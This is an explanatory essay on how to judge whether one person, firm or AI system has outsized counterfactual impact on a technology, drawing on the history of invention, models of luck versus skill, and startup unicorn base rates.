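# Judging Whether One Actor or System Can Have an Outsized Impact on a Transformative Technology

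## What it means for one actor to matter to a technology

Historians, economists and forecasters have long disagreed about how far one person, company, government or movement can change the course of a technology, and the same question now applies to individual AI systems. An actor has an *outsized impact* if its effect on a technology's timing, direction or control is far larger than that of a typical participant. Wealth and fame are weak evidence of it, because people also become rich and famous for things that somebody else would have done a few months later. The history of the telephone illustrates this difficulty.

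On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire. The first was a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf and an amateur inventor. The second, which arrived hours later, was a caveat (a formal notice of an invention still under development) from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor with many electrical patents. Gray wrote in the *Gray Caveat* that his device was meant to let people far apart hold "actual conversations".

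*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) traces how Gray and Bell each arrived at the invention. Both were trying to build a telegraph that could carry many messages on one wire, for which the inventor could expect to name his own price. Gray concluded in January 1875 that a simple device could transmit the voice, and Bell reached the same conclusion by that summer. Gray then set the idea aside, and in October 1875 he wrote to his attorney that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". After the two filings, he could still have contested Bell's claim by submitting a full application the next day, but his attorney and his financial backer advised against it, and he dropped the matter. Bell's backer also preferred the telegraph, but Bell kept working on the telephone. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were improved versions of an instrument he had built in 1875.

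Judging by the patent filings, the telephone would have arrived almost as soon without Bell. But Gray had the same idea without Bell's conviction that it was worth selling. In June 1876 he saw Bell's telephone at work and still thought its commercial value would be limited. Other people might have supplied that conviction. Lemley (2011), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, notes that Thomas Edison was working on the same problem, and concludes that Bell owes his iconic status as much to victories in court and in the market as to his laboratory. Bell's fame and fortune therefore don't settle how long the telephone would have taken without him. Gray also influenced Bell, who sped up his own work when he heard of Gray's in 1874, so without Gray, Bell might also have finished later.

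### The basic terms

A *transformative technology* changes how a whole society works, not just one trade. The line is hard to draw. Lemley, a legal scholar writing about patents, treats an invention as "pioneering" if it creates a new market, opens opportunities in several existing markets, or makes a market's existing technologies obsolete. The same test can work here if we also require the changes to reach most of an economy.

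An *actor* is a person, firm, state or movement. A *system* is an AI model together with all its running copies. If an operator shuts down one copy, another can take over its task, so a single copy is replaceable almost by definition. The model as a whole may not be, so the useful comparison is between a world with the model and a world without it.

That comparison is an example of *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor. If a technology arrives in 1876 and would otherwise have arrived in 1879, the actor's impact on its timing is three years.

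A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. In a single week of March 1876, the Patent Office granted some 270 patents, including Bell's and ones for an ironing table and a teapot handle. If no other patent from that week changed society, the base rate for the week is 1 in 270, or about 0.4%. This is too high as a general figure, because the week was chosen for including Bell's patent. If the reference class is narrowed to, say, five inventors who had financial backing and were trying to send sounds by wire, the same single success gives a base rate of 20%. Both figures are correct for their reference class, and much of the disagreement between forecasters is about which class the actor belongs to.

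In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, a few cases account for most of the total. If one firm in a hundred is worth $900 million and the other ninety-nine are worth $1 million each, that one firm holds 90% of the value. The average value is about $10 million, ten times what the typical firm is worth, so the average poorly describes what any particular founder should expect.

Some philosophers have given counterfactual impact a more exact form. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider a feature of the world, such as the use of a certain keyboard layout, and an event that may have caused it. Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the share of that duration which is due to the event. Significance is the average value the feature adds per unit of time during the extra time. Multiplied together, the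 three give the change in value that the event made:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

In their example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. The event makes the feature present in all four periods instead of only the second and third. Persistence is then 4, contingency is 2/4, and significance is (1 + 8)/2, or 4.5. Their product is 9, which equals the total value of the two extra periods.

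Under this framework, even a famous inventor may account for only a small share of a technology's use. If a device stays in use for a hundred years and its inventor brought it forward by two, the contingency of its use on the inventor is 2%. Uncertainty about what would have happened without the inventor can raise this figure considerably. If there was an 80% chance that a rival would have produced the device one year later and a 20% chance that nobody would have done so for thirty years, the expected delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 years, although the most likely delay is one year. MacAskill and colleagues allow for such cases by using expected durations instead of known ones.

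### Timing, form and control

An actor can speed up a technology or hold it back, change the form it takes, or determine who may use it and on what terms. In practice, an actor may be decisive for one of these effects and have no influence on the others.

While James Watt was working on the steam engine, other people were experimenting along similar lines. According to Lemley, Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton contributed a particular implementation, not the concept. Their broad patents gave them a good deal of control. To avoid those patents, rivals looked for other designs, and in Lemley's account one of these made steam engines practical. If so, Watt's control shaped the later form of the technology in a direction he had not chosen.

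Eli Whitney had the opposite experience with the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. He replaced the traditional rollers with wire teeth that turned through slits, which was a real change of form, though other mechanics were making toothed gins at about the same time. He couldn't control the technology, because copies sprang up everywhere and he had great trouble enforcing his patent. The Wright brothers flew first, but Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better aircraft, and Lemley holds that the Wrights' lawsuits delayed those aircraft by more than a decade. An actor who makes a technology appear sooner can thus slow its spread by trying to control it, and may speed it up or slow it down overall.

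An actor can even affect a technology's timing without inventing much. American schoolbooks credit Robert Fulton with the steamboat, but he came decades after other claimants, and the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan ridiculed the idea that he had invented it. Yet *On Geniuses and Heroes* (Ballandonne, 2017) recounts that Gilfillan also placed Fulton at the turning point of steamboat history. In his account, progress was slow before Fulton and rapid afterward because Fulton made money from his boat, which persuaded other inventors that the business was worth entering.

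### Exceptional individuals or a social process

These cases raise an old dispute over whether individuals or their times shape history. The best-known statement of the individualist side comes from lectures that the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle gave in 1840. In *The Great Man Theory of History*, Carlyle argues that the history of what people have accomplished is at bottom the history of the great men who worked in the world. Critics were already replying that the times produce the person. Carlyle answered that some eras badly needed a great man and went to ruin because none came. This argument is better than its reputation suggests, because it draws attention to unmet needs, which any list of successful inventions leaves out. But Carlyle had no way to tell whether a given ruin was due to a missing person. He also admitted that tradition inflates its heroes, so that a great man "becomes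 tenfold greater when dead".

The economist Joseph Schumpeter held a more sober version of the view. He separated invention from innovation, which meant putting new things into business practice, and thought that only innovation changes an economy. He called the people who carry it out entrepreneurs. Ballandonne argues that Schumpeter saw leadership, of a kind he considered unromantic, as the entrepreneur's distinctive quality, and that later economists misread him when they describe the entrepreneur as a hero or genius, as they often do. Individualism therefore requires only that somebody, genius or not, acted where others with the same knowledge would not have. On Hounshell's evidence, that describes Bell rather well.

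The historian G. Pascal Zachary tried to revive the argument in *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (Technology and Society, 2025). His main example is Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who had no engineering training but led the company's work on the Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone. Zachary writes that few who worked with Jobs would agree that he was a replaceable cog. That may be true, but his colleagues couldn't observe what would have happened without him. Zachary offers the essay more as a provocation than as proof, and he extends the claim from individuals to teams because he thinks lone inventors are now rare.

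Gilfillan, who published his main books on invention in 1935, took the other side. He saw "no indication that any individual's genius has been necessary" to any important invention, in a sentence Zachary quotes. Ballandonne finds two arguments behind this position. The first is that inventors build on their predecessors' work, so they cannot claim the whole result. The second is that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, so none of them was necessary to it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr named the second argument the "dispensability axiom".

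Gilfillan (1964), in *Invention and the Patent System*, a study for a committee of the US Congress, compared inventors to waiters. A diner would die without food, and the waiter brings it, but nobody tips as if for a saved life, because there are other waiters. Inventors are likewise "individually dispensable although necessary as a class". Gilfillan acknowledged that this depends on whether the inventor's services are unique or whether there is a labour market to hire from. Losing one person hardly matters when ten thousand capable people are working on a problem, but it might when there are only three. Despite calling inventors dispensable, Gilfillan described them in ways that better fit the second case. He called Fulton a most brilliant inventor and wrote that technical progress owes a great debt to genius. Ballandonne attributes this tension to Gilfillan's elitist and eugenicist outlook.

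The two sides may also be describing different scales. Schumpeter corresponded with Gilfillan in the 1930s and saw no contradiction between the two views. He wrote that electric energy accumulates continuously and is then released all at once in lightning; the conditions for an innovation can likewise build up gradually while the innovation itself disrupts an industry. Abbott Payson Usher, a historian of technology and a friend of Schumpeter's, took a position between the two. According to SIGCIS's *Debunking the myth of individual genius*, a post on a mailing list for historians of computing, Usher regarded inventions such as the steam engine as social accomplishments that consist of many small acts of insight by individuals.

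The positions nevertheless lead to different expectations. If Gilfillan is right, important inventions should usually have several independent makers, a field should carry on much as before when it loses a leading figure, and technical progress should show few large jumps. If the individualist view is right, some inventions should go unmade for years after the necessary knowledge and materials exist, the loss of particular people should do lasting damage, and the same people should succeed repeatedly. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Zachary quotes, uses this last point to argue that serial entrepreneurs would probably not exist if success were mostly luck. His argument is not conclusive, because even a lucky first success brings money and reputation that make the next one easier. Evidence of duplicate invention is also limited, because it bears mainly on when a technology is invented and much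 less on who ends up controlling it.

### Four questions for a forecaster

A forecaster can more easily judge whether a living person, a company or an AI system will have an outsized impact by asking separately how rare such success is, how much of it is luck, who would have done the same thing otherwise, and how long the effect lasts.

Rarity comes first because it is a matter of base rates, which apply before anything is known about the particular actor. Luck limits how well anyone can pick out the successful actor in advance. People easily forget this afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. But luck does not make the impact itself smaller, since an actor who gains control of a technology by a few hours' good fortune still controls it.

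The *replacement rate*, the yearly chance that someone else would do what the actor did, is a useful measure of how replaceable an actor is. If that chance is a constant 50%, the average wait is two years; at 2%, it is fifty years. The rate can differ across one actor's contributions. For example, Gray could have replaced Bell as the author of a patent, but he showed no desire to replace him as the promoter of a telephone business.

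Finally, how long an effect lasts can overturn a conclusion that the other three answers support. By Lemley's account, Edison's main inventive contribution to the light bulb was a filament made from a particular species of bamboo. It worked better than the carbonized paper of earlier bulbs, but other inventors surpassed it within about a generation. Bell's company, by contrast, grew to dominate the telephone industry, so even someone who thinks Bell advanced the telephone by only a few months could reasonably hold that he had a lasting effect on who controlled it.

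## How luck and skill combine in extreme success

The simplest model of success adds two quantities:

outcome = skill + luck

Skill is any lasting quality of an actor that helps it succeed, and luck is every influence on the result unrelated to that quality. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used this model to ask why predictions of success so often fail.

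"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" describes two imaginary worlds. In the skill world, equally skilled actors get almost equal results, so anyone who could measure skill could predict success. In the luck world, the results of equally skilled actors vary nearly as much as those of the whole population, so knowing their skill hardly helps to predict success. Both worlds can produce the same heavy-tailed distribution of success, so the existence of a few giant winners in an industry is no evidence that they were much more able than the rest.

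The *luck share* measures where a field lies between these extremes. It is the part of the variation in outcomes that stable differences between actors do not explain:

luck share = variance among equally skilled actors / variance among all actors = 1 − R²

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. R² is the share of variance that a prediction accounts for, in this case the best possible prediction from skill. If the variance is 100 across all firms and 80 among equally skilled firms, R² is 20% and the luck share is 80%.

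Luck's share of the variation in success depends on which group one looks at. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a "paradox of skill", which they trace to the organisation theorist James March. Each round of selection removes the least skilled candidates, so those who remain are very good but differ little from one another. Suppose skill and luck vary equally among applicants, so that luck's share is 50%. If selection cuts the variance of skill to a quarter and leaves the variance of luck unchanged, luck's share among the survivors is 1/1.25, or 80%. March found something like this among school superintendents in Wisconsin, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not differ detectably from person to person. Likewise, the heads of leading laboratories could all be exceptionally able even if luck explained much of the variation in their success.

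Martin and colleagues also measured how well they could predict one kind of success, the number of times a tweet is reposted. They collected 852 million tweets containing web links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015, then fitted statistical models to the first three weeks of data and tested them on the last. Models that used only the content of a tweet explained less than 5% of the variance in reposts. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, explained nearly 20%. Adding the user's past success raised this to 42%, or 48% among tweets with complete data, and further information added almost nothing.

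The best result puts luck's share for those tweets at no more than 52%, because better measures of skill could only lower it. Martin and colleagues suspect that much of that share is true randomness, since past success alone predicted nearly as well as all their measures combined, but those measures may all have missed the same thing. In their simulations of a similar network, perfect knowledge allowed much better predictions, but even small errors in judging a message's appeal removed much of that advantage, which partly supports their view.

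All these predictions used only what one could know before a message began to spread. Forecasts that also use early results do much better, such as predictions of a film's total takings from its opening weekend. This is because early success tends to bring more success, whatever caused it. Most forecasts about an established company are easier for the same reason. A forecaster may therefore correctly predict that the leader will stay ahead without any evidence that its people are unusually skilled.

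### The best of 10,000

Suppose 10,000 people compete once, and skill explains 20% of the variance in their results. Suppose also that skill and luck are independent and normally distributed. How skilled should we expect the winner to be?

The usual unit for such questions is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The best of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If skill explains 20% of the variance, the correlation between skill and results is the square root of 0.20, or about 0.447. The winner's expected skill is the product of the two numbers:

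0.447 × 3.85 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations of skill above the mean

The same calculation for luck gives 0.894 × 3.85, or about 3.4 standard deviations, so the winner was almost certainly very lucky, and is probably skilled too.

| Share of variance due to skill | Winner's expected skill, in standard deviations above the mean | People in 10,000 with at least that much skill |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | about 430 |
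| 50% | 2.7 | about 30 |
| 80% | 3.4 | about 3 |

The last column helps show how replaceable the winner is. With a luck share of 80%, we should expect several hundred competitors to be at least as skilled as the winner, which is close to Gilfillan's picture of a field with thousands of capable people, while with a luck share of 20% we should expect only a handful. By the same calculation, the most skilled of the 10,000 can expect a result only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean when the luck share is 80%, so about 430 people will typically finish ahead of them.

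If the winner competes again with new, independent luck, the expected result is 0.20 × 3.85, or about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. That is better than roughly 78% of the field but far below a winning result. Statisticians call this fall regression to the mean, and it happens even when the winner's skill has not changed.

The winner is still the best person to bet on, because expected skill in this model rises in a straight line with results, which gives the winner the highest expected skill. That conclusion depends on the bell curve, which describes few of the outcomes that matter in technology. Company values and citation counts have much heavier tails, and they seem to come more from multiplying skill and luck than from adding them.

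### The Q-model

The Q-model, which the network scientist Roberta Sinatra and colleagues introduced in 2016 for scientific careers, multiplies them. The impact of a work is its maker's personal factor, Q, times a random draw, p:

impact = Q × p

A scientist's Q stays the same throughout their career, while each work draws a new p from a distribution that everyone in the field shares. A work has the same impact whether a scientist with a Q of 10 draws a p of 100 or one with a Q of 100 draws a p of 10. Taking logarithms turns the product Qp into a sum, log impact = log Q + log p, which is the skill-plus-luck model again.

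The two parts can be separated only over a whole career, because Q affects all of a person's works and each draw of p affects just one. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) estimated Q by averaging the logarithm of impact across a person's works. For film directors, it measured impact by the number of ratings on the Internet Movie Database. Christopher Nolan had the highest Q, at 1,719, because many of his films drew large audiences. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, had a Q of 4.8. None of his other films came close to its number of ratings, so under the model *Casablanca* was a very lucky draw.

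If p is random, any of a person's works should be equally likely to be their most successful. Janosov and colleagues found this pattern in film, music, books and science, using data on more than four million people. Stanley Kubrick's biggest film came thirty years into his career, while Michael Jackson's biggest hit came much earlier in his. A forecaster therefore cannot infer from someone's age or career stage that they have already done their most important work, though a person who will produce few more works has few chances left to surpass their earlier ones.

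The number of works someone produces matters for the same reason. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the logarithms of Q and p vary about equally, someone with an average Q who produces ten works can expect the best one to match a typical work by someone whose Q is 1.5 standard deviations higher. Some of what looks like exceptional talent may therefore be the result of many attempts.

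Janosov and colleagues compared the luck share of the logarithm of impact across 28 creative fields and found that it was above one half in every field. Classical music and hip-hop had the lowest value, 0.507. Engineering was at 0.523, books at 0.546, and space science and astronomy at 0.555. These differences are small, so the ranking of fields matters less than their similarity. For a technology forecaster, a luck share of about one half is a reasonable starting point for the impact of a single work, but not for the success of a company, because nobody can launch the same company repeatedly to estimate its Q.

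The draws are not perfectly independent either. Other researchers have found hot streaks, in which a person's best works cluster at a random point in their career. During a streak, one success predicts the next, which the basic Q-model does not allow for.

A more serious objection is that Q may reflect advantages other than skill. A scientist at a famous university may get more citations for every paper because of the university, and someone with an early success may get more attention for everything that follows. Either advantage would raise Q if it lasted. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledged that their mathematics would be the same if Q reflected education or institution. M. V. Simkin went further and argued that Q tracks promotion more than the quality of the work.

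The objection matters a good deal for counterfactual impact. If Q measures ability, the contribution would be lost without the person, but if it largely reflects the person's position, someone else in the same post might have done nearly as well.

### Open-source careers before and after ChatGPT

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested these ideas on open-source programmers, who publish code that anyone may use. Many of these programmers release packages, which are components that other programs build on. They reconstructed the careers of 6.15 million contributors from the public record of the code-sharing site GitHub between 2015 and September 2025, and could measure impact for the 908,000 whose projects published packages.

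They counted each person's contribution to a project as one work. They measured its impact by the number of other packages that had come to depend on the project five years later, directly or through one intermediary, and divided the credit by each person's share of the code changes. They compared each work only with others from the same year and software community. To avoid choosing a method for its results, they registered 54 versions of the analysis in advance, explored the data for half of the contributors, then repeated the analysis on the other half.

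A contributor's biggest success came at a nearly random point in their career. On a scale where 0 is the start of a career and 1 is its last work, the biggest success came at 0.548 on average, compared with 0.562 expected by chance. The chance figure is above one half because a career has a whole number of works; in a career of five, the average position is 3/5. The biggest successes therefore came slightly earlier than expected, and the difference was larger in long careers. Ibrahim and Zaki think early works may simply have collected more attention.

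To separate lasting advantage from momentum, they looked at how similar two works by the same person were in impact, depending on how many works apart they stood. They fitted the formula

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

where r(k) is the correlation between works k steps apart. A lasting personal advantage keeps even distant works similar, which gives the constant A. Momentum, where one success temporarily lifts the next, fades with distance, which gives the second term, since ρ is less than 1.

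In the main version, stable differences between contributors explained about a quarter of the variance in impact in both halves of the data (A ≈ 0.25). The remaining three quarters or so was luck, with momentum counted as luck. This luck share is probably somewhat too high, because 63% of works had no measurable impact, which makes stable differences harder to detect.

Ibrahim and Zaki also report that the lasting factor accounts for only about a fifth of the persistence in a person's impact, and momentum for the rest. This estimate, A/(A + B), is much less secure. A is 0.254 and the ratio is 0.189, so A + B is about 1.34. That sum is the value of the fitted correlation curve at distance zero, where there are no pairs of works to observe, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. When Ibrahim and Zaki left out a period for which they had interpolated missing data, the ratio rose to 0.35 in one half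 of the contributors and 1.00 in the other. They therefore treat the division between the lasting factor and momentum as unsettled. They also interpret the lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and position, for the reason Sinatra and colleagues gave.

Ibrahim and Zaki's results do not settle whether generative AI helped weaker programmers catch up or strengthened those already ahead. They compared the same people before 2020 and from January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, this time measuring impact after two years. Among 421 contributors in the confirming half, the share of variance due to the stable factor rose from 0.29 to 0.38. But it also rose by 0.06 in an earlier group, whose members had only grown older between two periods before ChatGPT. Comparing the two changes directly gave an estimated effect of the new era of +0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from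 −0.22 to +0.23.

This is weak evidence that nothing changed. The study could not have ruled out a shift of 0.2, which would be most of the stable factor's usual size. It compares time periods rather than AI users with non-users, and it leaves out newcomers, who might have gained the most. The data end in September 2025 and each work needed two years to gather impact, so the later works date mostly from 2023 and provide little evidence about the far more capable coding systems of 2026.

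### When the top performers are not the most able

In both the Q-model and the best-of-10,000 calculation, a better result means higher expected skill, however large the luck share. In 2012 the management scholars Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed that this can fail at the very top, where the most successful performers may have lower expected skill than those just below them. Denrell explains on his website that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics more than exceptional skill.

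In a hypothetical example, half of 400 firms are highly skilled. Half of the skilled firms and half of the others sell in a steady market, where customers judge products on their merits. The rest sell in a self-reinforcing market, where customers buy whatever is already popular.

| Firms | Modest result | Good result | Spectacular result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-skill, steady market | 50 | 50 | 0 |
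| 100 low-skill, steady market | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 high-skill, self-reinforcing market | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 low-skill, self-reinforcing market | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of these firms that are highly skilled | 42% | 70% | 55% |

Skill helps in both markets, but firms with good results are more likely to be highly skilled than firms with spectacular ones. Spectacular success can come only from the self-reinforcing market, where early luck decides most of the outcome and low-skill firms do almost as well as the others. Good results come from both markets, and in the steady market they are strong evidence of skill.

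The reversal requires actors to differ in how strongly success leads to more success, and the observer must be unable to see or correct for this. Those differences must also be large compared with the differences in skill. Liu and Tsay think this is likely after several rounds of selection have left survivors with similar skill. Skill alone must also almost never produce extreme results. If 20 of the high-skill firms in the steady market had moved from good to spectacular results, 76% of the spectacular successes would have been highly skilled, against 63% of the good ones, and the usual rule would hold. It also holds in the original table when firms are compared only within the self-reinforcing market, where 50% of firms with good results and 55% of those with spectacular results are highly skilled.

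Variable results can have the same effect without any self-reinforcement. March showed in 1991 that when very many firms compete for first place, the winner is likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. For example, a steady firm's results might average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while an erratic firm's average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The steady firm is more likely to score above 1, but if winning takes a score of 6, the erratic firm has a chance of about 1 in 44 and the steady firm about 1 in 3.5 million.

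Even when all firms face the same kind of luck, the tail of its distribution can be decisive. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated firms with a skill of either 0 or 1, each equally likely, whose performance was skill plus luck. In one version luck followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the other it followed a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has such a long tail that enormous values are fairly common. The probability that a firm is highly skilled, given its performance, follows from the formulas for the two distributions:

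| Performance | Normal luck | Long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 4 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Under normally distributed luck, a score of 10 is thousands of times more likely for a skilled firm than for an unskilled one. Under long-tailed luck, any firm that scores 10 must have been extremely lucky, and one point of skill barely changes how much luck it needed, so the score provides almost no evidence about whether the firm is skilled.

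Denrell and colleagues let 50 such firms compete, replacing the worst tenth in every period. When each firm kept its initial luck for life and luck was normally distributed, the oldest firms were the most likely to be skilled. When this lasting luck was long-tailed, the skilled share rose with age at first and then fell back towards one half, because only firms with extreme luck survived for very long. The decline disappeared when every firm drew new luck in each period, even from the long-tailed distribution, because a firm then had to survive many periods with different luck, and skill helped in each of them.

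The standard rule, that the best results point to the most able actors, is reliable when luck has thin tails, when luck is redrawn often, or when success reinforces itself equally for all the actors compared and luck does not outweigh skill in extreme cases. It is also more reliable when skill has a long tail, because a few actors are then good enough to reach the top without extreme luck. The rule holds in the Q-model because everyone in a field is assumed to draw luck from the same log-normal distribution. That assumption is doubtful for technology companies, because a social network becomes more useful with each new member, while a machine-tool maker gains much less from each new customer.

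Evidence from outside the simulations fits the reversal but does not prove it. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single typically peaked between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. Liu and Tsay also cite a study in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Both are imperfect measures of the skill in question, because a follow-up single may fail when tastes change, and cognitive ability is only part of what makes someone good at a well-paid job.

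The dip does not always come at the top. Liu and Tsay surveyed academics and found that among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, more citations could go with fewer votes for real impact. They attribute this to mediocre papers that reach this range through a famous author or a fashionable topic, while some better papers with a poor start get stuck just below it. Denrell and Liu derive a similar result for products in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*. When customers care about popularity as well as quality, a larger market share can indicate lower expected quality. Being in first place is therefore not enough reason to trust a company less than the one in second.

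Self-reinforcement also changes how much evidence of skill a second success provides, which bears on Thiel's argument that serial entrepreneurs would hardly exist if success were mostly luck. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022) imagine agents who are equally likely to be of high or low quality. On the first attempt, high-quality agents succeed 60% of the time and low-quality agents 40%. Success brings money and contacts, which raise the chances on the next attempt to 70% for high-quality agents and 59.5% for low-quality agents. Failure lowers the chances to 50% and 20%.

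After one success, the probability that an agent is of high quality is 60%. A second success raises it only to 64%, because nearly every agent with the resources that follow a first success does well. If the chances of success had stayed at 60% for high-quality agents and 40% for low-quality ones, two successes would have raised it to 69%. For an agent who fails and then succeeds, the probability rises from 40% after the failure to 62.5%, almost the same as for an agent who succeeds twice. If low-quality agents succeeded after a failure only 5% of the time, it would rise to 87%, well above the 64% for an agent with two successes.

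Denrell and colleagues found such a pattern in professional ice hockey. Canadians who reached the National Hockey League after at first missing out on the country's Junior League scored more points and earned higher salaries than those who had got in. Songs in an artificial music market showed a similar pattern. But the effect occurs only if early failure hurts weak agents proportionally more than strong ones. If early success instead gives strong agents a larger boost, as it might if only able founders can use a lot of money well, a second success is highly informative about ability, and failure after a first success is a particularly bad sign.

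A firm of average ability that comes to dominate its market through early luck still controls that market. But if another firm would otherwise have become just as dominant, the lucky firm's counterfactual impact comes mainly from what it does with its position that a rival would not have done.

People generally don't make such corrections unprompted. In experiments reported in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, Hong and Henrich (2026) found that people systematically underestimate chance when they judge performance and give too much credit or blame to skill and effort. Liu and Tsay argue that copying the most successful is still often sensible, since in many settings they are both luckier and better than the rest. But copying misleads where early luck compounds, because the most conspicuous successes there are the least worth copying.

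## How often founders and companies reach extreme success

Startups provide unusually good base rates for extreme success because investors record which companies they fund and what those companies are later worth. The usual benchmark is a valuation of $1 billion. A valuation is the price of a whole company, calculated from what investors most recently paid for part of it. In 2013 the investor Aileen Lee named startups that reach this benchmark *unicorns* to convey how rare they were.

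Startups usually first sell shares to outside investors in a seed round, often before they have much of a product. Walker (2026), in *Consensus Venture Capital Pushes Toward Extreme Outcomes*, examined 5,700 startups that raised seed rounds between 2016 and 2020, using data from Carta, which keeps share records for startups. About 2.6% of them, or some 150 companies, reached a valuation of $1 billion at some point. Walker also divided the startups into four equal groups by their seed valuation. From the lowest-valued group to the highest, the rates were 0.8%, 1.5%, 2.6% and 5.6%.

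The most expensive startups were thus seven times as likely as the cheapest to become unicorns, but they were no more likely to reach 50 times their seed valuation, which about 6% of startups in every group did. A startup that begins at $20 million reaches $1 billion with that growth, while one that begins at $5 million reaches only $250 million. The seed prices were still informative, because if investors had set them at random, the cheap startups would have grown by larger multiples than the expensive ones. Walker's data cannot show whether investors recognised better companies or helped make them better, since a high valuation usually comes with a larger investment.

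An older estimate is close to Carta's. Othman and Speiser (2021), in *What Percentage of AngelList Seed-Stage Startups Become Unicorns?*, used 2,622 seed investments from 2013 to 2019 on AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups. They did not count unicorns directly. They found that 48% of the investments had risen in value, and judged from five recent unicorns that an investment had to grow 27.5-fold for the company to reach $1 billion. They then estimated that 5.1% of the investments that had risen would grow that much:

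0.48 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0245, or about 2.5%

The rate was lower for earlier startups. Othman and Speiser cite a count by the research firm CB Insights, which followed about 1,100 US companies that raised seed rounds between 2008 and 2010. By August 2018, 12 of them, slightly more than 1%, had become unicorns. The AngelList method gives a similar 0.94% for startups seeded in 2013. Part of the later increase is probably due to higher valuations across the market, which make a fixed $1 billion threshold easier to reach.

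### Choosing the denominator

The same kind of success can look almost impossible or fairly common, depending on which companies the forecaster starts from.

| Starting group | Outcome | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| All new US businesses | $1 billion valuation | 0.02% |
| US companies with a first round of venture capital | $1 billion valuation | 2% to 3% |
| Startups in the top quarter by seed valuation | $1 billion valuation | 5.6% |
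| Existing unicorns | $10 billion valuation within nine months | 2.4% |

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. The share of venture-backed companies that become unicorns can be estimated by dividing the number of new unicorns in a year by the number of companies that receive their first venture funding in a year. The *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026), from the data company PitchBook, counts 197 new unicorns worldwide in 2025. If 54% of these were American, as among unicorns in general, there were about 107 new American unicorns. According to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, between about 3,500 and 5,700 US companies a year received their first venture funding from 2015 to 2025. Dividing 107 by those totals gives 1.9% to 3.0%, which agrees well with Carta's figure. Americans start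 several hundred thousand businesses a year, and if the number is 500,000, the rate among all new businesses is about 1 in 4,700.

The base rate is therefore about a hundred times higher for venture-funded firms. The gap in employment is similar. ITIF's *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment* (2025) reports that venture-funded firms made up 0.2% of US firms between 2018 and 2022 but employed 12.5% of the workforce. Some of this difference must be due to the money itself, and some to investors choosing firms that would have grown anyway.

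Existing unicorns have already passed the stages at which most companies fail. *VCs are minting decacorns at a record pace* (Shen, 2026) reports that 42 companies reached $10 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year. That is 2.4% of some 1,700 unicorns, though the true rate is a little lower because a few of the 42 skipped the unicorn stage. A unicorn's chance of growing to $10 billion within nine months was about the same as a newly funded startup's chance of ever reaching $1 billion. Applying the rate for new businesses to a company that already leads its field would be a serious mistake.

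The way researchers build a data set can also distort the rate. Lee's original count found 39 unicorns among US software companies started since 2003. She put this at 0.07% of venture-backed software startups, according to The Fund CFO Newsletter's *#128 VC Unicorns Update! 2023 vs. 2013*. Her percentage implies about 56,000 startups, many of which had presumably had little time to grow, which would make the rate too low. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (2025) uses a data set of 10,825 founders, of whom 8.5% count as successful because their company was worth, sold for or raised more than $500 million. The unsuccessful founders are those whose companies raised between $100,000 and $4 million. Because the data set leaves out everyone in between, 8.5% is far too high as a base rate, though the data is useful for training a prediction model.

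### How concentrated success is

Most unicorns are worth far less than the few largest companies. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, account for more than two thirds of the total market value of all the companies it has funded. The average company in that top group is therefore worth about 400 times as much as the average of the others. One such company can earn an investor more than all their other investments combined. According to Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had made 320 times that amount by 2005.

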